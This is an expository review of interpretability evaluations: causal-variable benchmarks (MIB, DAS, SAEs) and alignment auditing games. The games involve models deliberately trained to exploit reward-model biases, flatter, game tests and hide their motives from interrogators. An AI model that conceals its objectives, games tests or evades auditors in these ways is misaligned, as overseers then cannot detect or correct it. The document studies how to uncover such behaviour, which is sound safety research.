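An interchange intervention tests whether part of a model's activation behaves like a variable in an algorithm, such as the carry in addition. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If the algorithm runs on the first sum but uses the carry from the second, it returns 32 instead of 42. The researchers run the model on both sums and copy part of an activation from the second run into the first. If the model now also answers 32, that part of the activation behaves like the carry. A method's score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model and the algorithm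 give the same answer after the intervention. MIB leaves out prompts that the model gets wrong without any intervention.

The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops it and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to copy. It looks for a few directions in the space of activations and swaps only what lies along them:

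new activation = b + PPᵀ(s − b)

Here b is the activation from the first run, s is the activation from the second, and the columns of P are the directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. Training adjusts P so that the model gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping individual neurons (the entries of the activation), principal components or SAE features. For these three, they trained a mask to choose which ones to swap. They also tried copying the whole activation. The scores below are averages over the model's layers:

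| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, multiple choice | Gemma | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right option, ARC (easy) | Llama | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | Llama | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry | Llama | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
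| Carry | Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

DAS scored highest almost everywhere, as expected, since its directions are trained for each variable. More surprisingly, SAE features averaged 1 to 14 points lower than neurons in all 16 comparisons. At the best single layer, SAE features beat neurons in three cases, each time by one point.

An unfair baseline is unlikely to explain this result, because neurons and SAE features had the same kind of mask and the same training answers. The result doesn't undermine the reply that SAEs are for discovery, since researchers named every variable in advance, and it doesn't rule out the immaturity reply. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that another unsupervised method beat SAEs by up to 15 points on multiple choice and beat the neuron mask in five of six RAVEL comparisons. This suggests that better unsupervised features are possible, though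 not that SAEs will provide them. The scores come from validation data rather than the private test set. In *PLOT* (2026), which uses MIB's multiple-choice task, DAS was still the most accurate method, and SAE features scored 0.756 against 0.857 for principal components.

MIB's designers had a stake in some of these results. Geiger had helped invent DAS, and other members of the team had helped develop the two versions of EAP-IG, so the success of those methods is weaker evidence than it would be from a neutral team. This is less of a concern for the SAE result, because three members of the team had earlier built a circuit method on SAE features and so had reason to want SAEs to do well.

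### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, turned MIB into an open contest in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams entered the circuit track:

- Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods, for example by averaging them.
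- Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training data and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. They also changed how the final circuit was assembled.
- Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the model instead of single connections.

Hirlimann and colleagues' team was the only one in the causal variable track. Eight of its nine members also belonged to Mondorf's team, and two members of Nikankin's team, Arad and Belinkov, helped organise the contest, so the teams were not fully independent of each other or of the organisers.

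The organisers scored circuits on the private test sets, which contain 1,000 examples for IOI but only 50 for multiple choice. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The table compares the best entry with the best of MIB's original methods for each combination that someone entered:

| Task and model | CMD, original | CMD, entry | CPR, original | CPR, entry |
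|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
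| ARC (easy), Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

The organisers call these gains notable, but they are uneven. On CMD, the entries improved on the original methods in two of the nine combinations, each time by 0.01. The original scores on IOI and arithmetic were already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement. On CPR, the entries improved in five of the nine combinations, by 0.03 to 0.31. The highest CPRs come from circuits that favour the right answer two or three times as strongly as the model does, so these circuits are useful for finding helpful components but describe the model poorly. No entry has a score on the model with the known circuit, so it is unknown whether the new methods find true connections more often.

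Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS with two methods. The "non-linear" method adds a small neural network that mixes the features during training. The simpler "orthogonal" method only passes the features through a curve that flattens large values.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Llama | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city | Llama | 58 | 70 | 70 |
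| Language of a city | Llama | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right option | Llama | 77 | not entered | 81 |
| Position of the right option | Qwen | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Answer letter | Llama | 94 | not entered | 95 |
| Answer letter | Qwen | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Carry | Llama | 54 | 53 | not entered |

The multiple-choice task has so few test questions that a gain of three or four points on it may be luck. The gains of 8 to 12 points on RAVEL are too large to be luck, because RAVEL has 1,000 test examples.

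### The objection to non-linear mappings

A high score might reflect the mapping's flexibility instead of anything the model does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme case in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Suppose a network solves a task and, roughly speaking, each layer keeps all the information in the input and can still lead to any output. If any mapping is allowed, interchange interventions can then match the network perfectly with practically any algorithm for the task. The mapping can compute the answer the algorithm would give from the activation, then produce a new activation that makes the network give that answer.

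Their experiments show that training can find such mappings. They trained a flexible non-linear mapping between an algorithm for IOI and language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all, and the mapping scored 100%. Linear mappings, which DAS uses, came close to this score only once the model had learned the task.

However, the flexible mapping scored poorly when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training data. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new inputs. Held-out data therefore gives some protection if it differs enough from the training data. MIB's private IOI set would be suitable, but nobody submitted an IOI entry to the causal variable track.

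Flexibility probably doesn't fully explain the RAVEL gains. The orthogonal method did about as well as the more flexible one, and it did not improve results on the carry, which a mapping able to fit anything should have done. RAVEL is also a demanding test, because half the interventions must leave the answer unchanged. But Arad and colleagues themselves say that researchers need more controls to show that the variable is in the model and not in the mapping. An obvious control would be to train the same method on a model with random weights, as Karvonen and colleagues did with SAEs.

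Some of the improvement may also come from a weak baseline, since Mueller and colleagues had not searched thoroughly for the best training settings. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) introduced a linear method that beat the published DAS scores on several MIB tasks. When they gave DAS the same data and amount of training, however, the two methods performed about equally. They used only linear mappings because of Sutter and colleagues' objection.

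### Problems with linear mappings

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions. Suppose one direction in a model distinguishes "man" from "woman", and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A mapping can link them so that copying the gender from one sentence to another changes "is" to "are". The model would then seem to use gender to choose the verb, even though English verbs don't change with gender. The researchers trained a mapping that did this in Pythia-1B, with only slightly more freedom than DAS has.

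They then turned to MIB's carry variable in Llama, which DAS had barely found. With the extra freedom, swapping the supposed carry changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. But when they deleted the two dimensions the mapping used, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the mapping controlled the answer in a way the model normally doesn't, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The same technique could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

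In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found a related problem in DAS itself. Copying one learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation, even though the whole contains that direction. In an earlier study of sentiment, one direction had 109.8% of the effect of the whole. This can happen when the rest of the activation has the opposite effect, and the usual training objective for DAS selects such directions because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the real input instead, most of the excess disappeared. They point out that a method that beats DAS, as in the shared task, may have located the variable better or only produced a larger excess.

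In 2024, Makelov and colleagues had already made a similar criticism of DAS, showing that swapping a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway in the model. Geiger and others replied that this effect might reveal real structure in the model. Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation measures how much of an effect the model produces by itself, but it doesn't settle that argument. The comparison is less useful on RAVEL, because copying the whole activation also changes facts that should stay the same.

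### What a leaderboard commits researchers to

MIB fixes the prompts, counterfactuals, measures and private test data before anyone submits a method, so entrants cannot choose or change the test to suit their results.

The commitment covers only the test, so entrants don't have to predict a score or say what result would make them give up on a method. They can practise on the public test set, submit only if the results look good, and leave out tasks. The shared task's organisers say many combinations have no entry, perhaps because of limited memory or computing time. A reader can't tell whether a missing entry is due to those limits or to a poor result that was never submitted.

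No defender appears to have committed in advance to judging a method by its results on MIB. None of the shared task's entries used SAEs, so the contest did not test defenders' replies about them. Mueller and colleagues came closest to making a prediction. After every method did poorly on the carry variable, they suggested that the models might lack this variable or represent it non-linearly, and they hoped that more complex features would do better, but they set no score or deadline. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, so there was little evidence for that hope.

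The orthogonal method scored 53 against 54 for DAS, which counts slightly against that hope, but nobody submitted the more flexible method for the carry. Mueller and colleagues also wrote that beating their baselines "will require genuine progress". The parasite features are a counterexample, because they control the carry better than DAS does without showing how Llama adds. A researcher who predicts that a new method will find the carry should therefore predict more than a higher score, for example that deleting the features it finds will make the model worse at sums that need a carry.

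## Blind auditing games, from human teams to software investigators

Researchers who enter MIB know which variable they are looking for, such as the carry in an addition. But someone who audits a new model for hidden faults doesn't know what the faults are, or whether there are any. Auditing games imitate this situation by having investigators search for a behaviour that someone else has planted.

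### Early versions of the game

Marks and others brought the format to language models in 2025, but the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had earlier suggested a version for image classifiers. In his game, one researcher secretly alters a classifier, for example so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher has to find the change with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the pictures the classifier gets wrong.

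Paul Colognese worked out rules for auditing games in November 2022, in a forum post listed on GreaterWrong's *ai auditing* page. A blue team claims that its method can detect some property inside a model, such as whether a chess-playing model searches for good moves. A red team builds one model that searches and one that plays random legal moves, and the blue team has to tell them apart. The blue team could do this by watching the models play, so a judge checks that it uses its method. The later games with language models let investigators use any tool they have, and measure a tool by how much it helps.

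Colognese also saw a difficulty that still affects these games. The red team has to be sure that its test model has the property internally, but the tools for checking this are the same ones the game is meant to test. In practice, red teams mostly infer the property from the model's behaviour.

A 2024 competition tested tools on image classifiers with planted faults, known as trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four of the entries, which aimed to help crowdworkers recognise the trojans. The entries set a new record on an earlier benchmark, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still hard. The competition also included four secret trojans, and *TextCAVs* (2024) reports that its method, which came third, identified all of them. Specialists may therefore succeed with a tool that crowdworkers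 struggle to use, so the result of a game depends on the investigators as well as the tool.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's March 2025 game used a fault that resembles a known problem in chatbot training. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores replies in place of human raters. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to replies that nobody wants, the chatbot can learn to produce them. This is one reason real chatbots flatter their users.

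The organisers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a general motive of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the organisers first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictitious academic paper attributed to a research group at the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless ones, such as liking recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The organisers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to hide why.

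The researchers left out the other five preferences as a check. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would have no reason to show the remaining five, but a model that tries to please reward models should act on any preference it has read about. As Colognese expected, this test infers the model's goal from its behaviour, but the inference is fairly good.

Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. This shows that auditors can find such an objective, but not which tool made the difference, because the teams did not all have the same access to the model and its training data. If a team with the model's weights, its training data and an SAE succeeded while a team that could only chat with the model failed, the reason could be the SAE, the data or the investigators' skill.

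Even if the teams had differed only in one tool, four teams would be too few to show that the tool helped. If three teams had a useless tool and the fourth didn't, and exactly one team lost, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the tool. Organisers could hardly recruit enough people to measure how much a tool helps, because expert auditors are rare and nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer.

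The UK's AI Security Institute has also run an auditing game, in which the auditors had to recognise models that deliberately underperform on tests.

### An open copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and published it with its training data. They started from the same synthetic documents. Then they had the model write several replies to each prompt, scored each reply by how many of the relevant biases it showed, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring replies to the two lowest. The resulting model also acted more often on five biases they had kept out of this training. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring replies, it generalised less well.

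Finally, they trained the model to keep its secret. Claude devised ways to extract a confession, sometimes knowing what the biases were, and the model learned to prefer evasive answers to frank ones. Before this stage, the model could tell a user who asked about its odd habits that they came from flaws in reward models, and even mention the Oxford study. Afterwards, it almost never confessed in runs of 100 automated interrogations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) finetunes the copy to answer in a second, honest persona. It found that without this persona, the copy admitted to exploiting its reward model 0% of the time.

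The copy is harder to audit than the original in at least one respect. Chatbots learn to limit what they reveal when writing as the assistant, so an auditor can try having the model write the user's next message instead, or continue a description of "the assistant" in the third person. On the original model, the first method revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%, but both almost never worked on the copy.

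Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on ordinary chats, without the synthetic documents. They ran the model on prompts from its training, ranked the features by their total activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the top 20. One feature was active both when the model recommended films, wrote needless decimal places or urged people to vote, and when it processed the documents that describe these biases. The model had apparently linked its separate habits to a common cause.

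It is less clear that an auditor would have noticed. In ordinary text, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so someone who looked up its usual examples might well have moved on to the next feature. The researchers knew the answer when they picked this feature out. They didn't run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team win one.

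### The agents of July 2025

Anthropic researchers then replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, a language model that plans and carries out an audit by itself. The agent could chat with the model from the 2025 game, search the model's training data and use an SAE. It won if it found the root cause of the model's strange behaviour. Each run started with no memory of earlier attempts, so the researchers could repeat the game many times and change one tool at a time.

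According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the root cause in at most 44% of runs. Chatting with the model was not enough. The agent seemed to need either interpretability tools or semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning instead of exact wording, to make progress. It did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on all three of the model's training sets, only the first of which contains the synthetic documents. A company auditing its own model would not know which set to look in. Under the conditions the researchers considered realistic, a single agent won 13% of the time.

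A common mistake was to settle on an early idea and stop looking for others. The researchers therefore had many agents work in parallel and passed their findings to another agent, which raised the win rate to 42%. According to Boyer, this agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 75% of the time. That agent therefore probably missed or rejected the correct answer quite often. Real auditors would have the same difficulty, because a wrong report can be written as confidently as a right one.

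The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do better here than on an unfamiliar model. Each run took three to eight hours.

They built two other agents for narrower jobs. One wrote behavioural tests for a fault that somebody had already described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the fault from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Here the researchers had planted the behaviours through written instructions to the model, and the agent sometimes got its answer from those instructions, which would not exist for a real fault.

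### Why the SAE needed the incriminating documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an SAE succeeded when the SAE was trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents. The July results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear for the uplift that defenders of SAEs had hoped for, even though the agent was searching for something it could not name in advance.

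An SAE learns features for whatever is common in its training data, so if many documents discuss the biases of reward models, it learns a feature for that subject. This feature becomes active when the model later adds chocolate to a recipe. The agent looks up the texts that activate the feature most strongly and finds the synthetic documents, which explain the behavior. The agent has therefore found the answer by reading the training data, which a search tool also lets it do.

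The SAE is still somewhat useful in this role because it leads the agent to the right documents without anyone having to think of a search term. But a real fault may come from a few documents among billions, or from many that each look harmless, and an SAE would then be unlikely to learn a feature for it. The poor results with all three training sets may have a similar cause, if the synthetic documents were a smaller share of what the tools had to cover.

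### How an NLA learns to describe activations

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reran the game to test whether an NLA could succeed where these SAEs had failed. The two models in an NLA, a verbalizer that writes the text and a reconstructor that reads it, both begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation comes from. Training has two stages:

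1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guesses.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer now writes its own descriptions and earns its reward for close reconstructions. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from readable text. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions.

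The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

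The warm start turned out to be necessary, because without it some early runs ended in garbled text even though explained variance kept rising. The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Once trained, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so auditors can only apply it to parts of a long conversation.

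### The game with NLAs

The new auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the 2025 game. They gave it different combinations of four tools: conversation with the model, a search tool for training data, an SAE and an NLA. They had trained the SAE and the NLA on generic text that did not include the synthetic documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives the win rates for auditors that had no training data to search.

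| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of an NLA | Effect of an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% without an NLA | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text, including the synthetic documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher win rate | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found text describing the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

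An auditor that wins 12% to 15% of the time still gives a wrong answer or none in most runs, but its success rate is at least four times the rate with the other tools. Games with human teams could hardly have revealed this difference, because organisers need roughly 115 runs with the tool and 115 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 3% and 13%.

The SAE had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. This counts against Peng and colleagues' earlier reply that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, since the auditor had to find a motive that nobody had described to it. Defenders never agreed to treat this game as a test, and they can point out that an SAE did help in July, though that SAE was trained on the documents that gave the answer away. The result is also disappointing after the promising feature in the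 open copy, though that was a different model with a different SAE.

Unexpectedly, auditors that could search only the pretraining text did better than auditors that could search all the training data. The auditor tended to attribute faults to the later stages of training, and if it had data from those stages, it mostly searched there. When it had only pretraining text, it would search for "reward model" and find the Oxford documents almost immediately. A sentence of advice about where to search, which takes almost no effort to write, might therefore have helped as much as an NLA.

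NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits auditors found. Their main benefit was to explain habits the auditor had already noticed by talking to the model.

### How the researchers scored the reports

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports against a written rubric. To win, the auditors had to establish that the model had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon. They could do this by naming the Oxford study, quoting training data about the biases, or showing internal states that represent the model's own behaviour as reward-model bias.

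The rubric extended the one from July. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the July rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to cover it. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automated grader agreed with them. They then froze the rubric and applied it to every run.

Freezing the rubric kept the researchers from adjusting it to improve the final win rates. But they had already seen some reports when they wrote it, and the new clause gives credit for the kind of evidence that an NLA produces. They had a reasonable motive, because an auditor without training data can hardly win under a rubric based mainly on evidence from that data, however well it understands the model. The clause isn't unfair to SAEs either, since a feature for reward-model bias would have satisfied it. Still, the win rates under both versions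 would be useful. If NLAs also win clearly more often under the July rubric, the change hardly matters.

The agreement on 22 reports is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy on others, because the researchers tuned the rubric on those same reports. A better check would use fresh reports and human graders who don't know which tools each auditor had. Someone would have to edit the reports first, because a quotation from an NLA would reveal that the auditor had one.

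The same company built the planted model, the game and the new tool, and Marks worked on both the 2025 game and the NLAs. The game is more than a year older than the published NLA work, so its designers probably didn't tailor it to NLAs. But the NLA researchers had more reason to get the best results from their own tool than from the SAE. They include Kantamneni, in whose earlier comparison on 113 datasets SAEs had performed poorly.

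### Hints that a real auditor would lack

The researchers placed the NLA and the SAE just before the middle of the model because earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained an NLA two thirds of the way through, where they had put their NLAs in other experiments, its output often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

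The source of the information in the NLA's output is also uncertain. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the planted model, so its weights contain what the synthetic documents taught. It may decode the idea of reward-model bias from the activation, or its training may have undone the copy's tendency to conceal this information, so that it tends to write about reward models whatever activation it receives. The researchers interpret the result as drawing out information already in the planted model. In an earlier check, the NLA sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

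An auditor who only wants to find the objective may not care which explanation is right, but it matters for the claim that NLAs explain activations and for the choice of baseline. If the knowledge comes from the verbalizer's weights, researchers should compare NLAs with methods that finetune the model to be honest and don't read activations, such as *Split Personality Training*. Researchers could test this by giving the same NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never saw the synthetic documents. If the NLA still writes about the Oxford study, the idea is coming from the verbalizer.

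### Invented details

NLAs often make false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details. For the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about other details.

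Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two ways of separating true claims from false ones. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this effect is too noisy to judge individual claims by. They tested both methods on claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. An auditor is more interested in claims about the model's motives, which can't be checked this way.

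An auditing game is easier than a real audit in one respect, because the grader knows the hidden objective. When reward-model bias appears in an NLA's output during the game, the grader knows the phrase is correct. An auditor of a real model would see the same phrase among many invented details and have to decide whether to pursue it. Running the same auditors on a model without a hidden objective would show how often they report one anyway.

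### What happens after a bad warm start

The warm start raises a further doubt, because an NLA first learns from descriptions that Claude guessed when prompted to imagine a model's thoughts. Other researchers tested how much these guesses matter by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one experiment, every guess ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA learned to repeat this sentence, but dropped it completely within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence never changed, it didn't help the reconstructor, and it took up space in a description of limited length.

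They then told Claude to make its guesses false. For example, Claude wrote that an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. Afterwards, another Claude model judged how many of the NLA's claims were plausible.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
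| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an NLA's descriptions are true, much as it was poor evidence of the quality of SAEs.

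This may be partly because a description can be mostly wrong and still contain the information the reconstructor needs. Even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached an explained variance of 0.67.

The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for the same model. Its ordinary NLA was also much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, which made far more plausible claims despite a lower explained variance of 0.61. So the problem may be milder in large models. Win rates in the auditing game don't depend on reconstruction either, since an auditor wins only by finding the objective. Entering an NLA with a false warm start in that game would help test whether auditors rely on what the descriptions say. If they do, they should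 win much less often with it than with an ordinary NLA.

### Use in real audits

Anthropic has also used NLAs to audit models with no planted fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, and NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers looked at five such conversations, each with a different language, and found the same early signs. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples.

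The NLA led to a correct hypothesis about a real fault, which most interpretability methods have not done. However, nobody gave the same problem to a team without an NLA. Such a team might have formed the same hypothesis, since a model answering English questions in Russian is already a strong reason to look for mismatched languages in the training data.

The team also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. To check these readings, they changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely. For example, they expected fewer signs in real use than in tests, and fewer after they rewrote test prompts to sound more natural. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Across eleven tests, the more natural prompts never produced more signs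 than the originals, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These predictions could have failed, and one test did expose a weakness. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. They therefore recommend using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. They accept that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also work.

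### The same secret each time

The human teams, the July agents and the NLA-equipped auditors all searched for the same objective, and anyone who used the open copy would do the same. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the planted model, and that uplift on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. AuditBench has since extended the format to many planted models. A later test on behaviour that nobody had planted found no benefit from NLAs.

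This objective may be unusually well suited to a tool that writes in English. The model was trained on many documents that name its biases, explain them and attribute them to a single cause, so the NLA had a ready-made description to produce. A motive that developed gradually during ordinary training might not be described anywhere in the data, and an NLA would have to put it into words for the first time.

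## Audits of many models with planted behaviours

In the single-model games, a tool could succeed or fail because of some peculiarity of that model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models for investigators to audit in *AuditBench*, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training a model not to confess.

### How AuditBench works

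Every target model is built from Llama 3.3 70B and answers as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives Anthropic researchers only praise. When given an impossible programming problem, a third writes code that only returns the answers the tests expect.

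The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the targets using 3,000 transcripts of chats in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. For the other half, they used 40,000 synthetic documents per behaviour, describing fictional evaluations where somebody noticed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked. In the benchmark's first version, transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions and had another model rewrite them without the admission. They trained half of the targets to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which also pushes a model away from the original confessions. After KTO, confession rates were only 1% to 2%.

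The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model working as an agent. It knows that the target has a planted behaviour but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them is right. By default the investigator can only chat with the target. In the other 12 configurations it also gets one of these tools:

| Type | Tool | What it does |
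|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prefilling | Makes the target continue an answer that the investigator has begun |
| Black-box | User sampling | Makes the target write the user's message |
| Black-box | Text completion | Makes the target continue plain text, outside any chat |
| Black-box | Petri | Supplies 50 test conversations that an automated auditor has already held |
| Automated black-box | Three tools, one for each of the first three methods | Has another model write up to 100 varied inputs at once |
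| White-box | SAE | Lists features active on 50 general prompts |
| White-box | Logit lens | Shows which words a middle layer's activations favour |
| White-box | Activation oracle | Describes activations in English |
| White-box | Two kinds of steering | Pushes the target towards honesty, or towards the state it is in when an answer begins with a confession |

The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each target, which makes 11,648 audits.

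### Which tools helped

An investigator that could only chat found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were automated versions of text completion (58.0%), user sampling (53.2%) and prefilling (51.6%). Without automation, the same three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chatting.

The averages hide large differences between the four kinds of target:

| Training of the target | White-box tools, average change from chatting | Automated text completion, success rate |
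|---|---|---|
| Documents, then imitation | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents, then KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts, then imitation | Within 1 point | About 31%, averaged over both transcript groups |
| Transcripts, then KTO | −3.8 points | About 31%, averaged over both transcript groups |

Text completion suits document-trained models because it repeats the task they were trained on. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 will readily write another, and the investigator can read the planted behaviour in it. SAEs had a similar advantage in Anthropic's earlier game when their own training data included the incriminating documents. Text completion may not reveal a real fault that nobody has written about.

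Among the white-box tools, activation oracles and steering based on confessions did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of target. Honesty steering made results worse, with 22.3% success overall. The other four white-box tools averaged about 51% on the easiest targets, compared with 40.2% for chatting.

On the hardest targets, which combine transcripts with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chatting. The best gain was 2.1 points, which could easily be due to chance with 224 runs per configuration.

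This result is worse for white-box tools than it may appear, because the design favoured them in one respect. AuditBench trained its targets to resist prompts and prefills but did nothing to hide the behaviour from tools that read activations. This should have hurt black-box tools more, yet they still won. Critics of interpretability did not choose the test either. Marks, who co-wrote AuditBench, had objected to DeepMind's harmful-prompt task.

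The scoring is lenient, since one correct guess in ten counts as a win. A company auditing its own model would have to follow up all ten guesses, and might find that none was right. The targets also keep any odd behaviours Llama already had, so an investigator can lose by reporting a genuine problem rather than the planted one.

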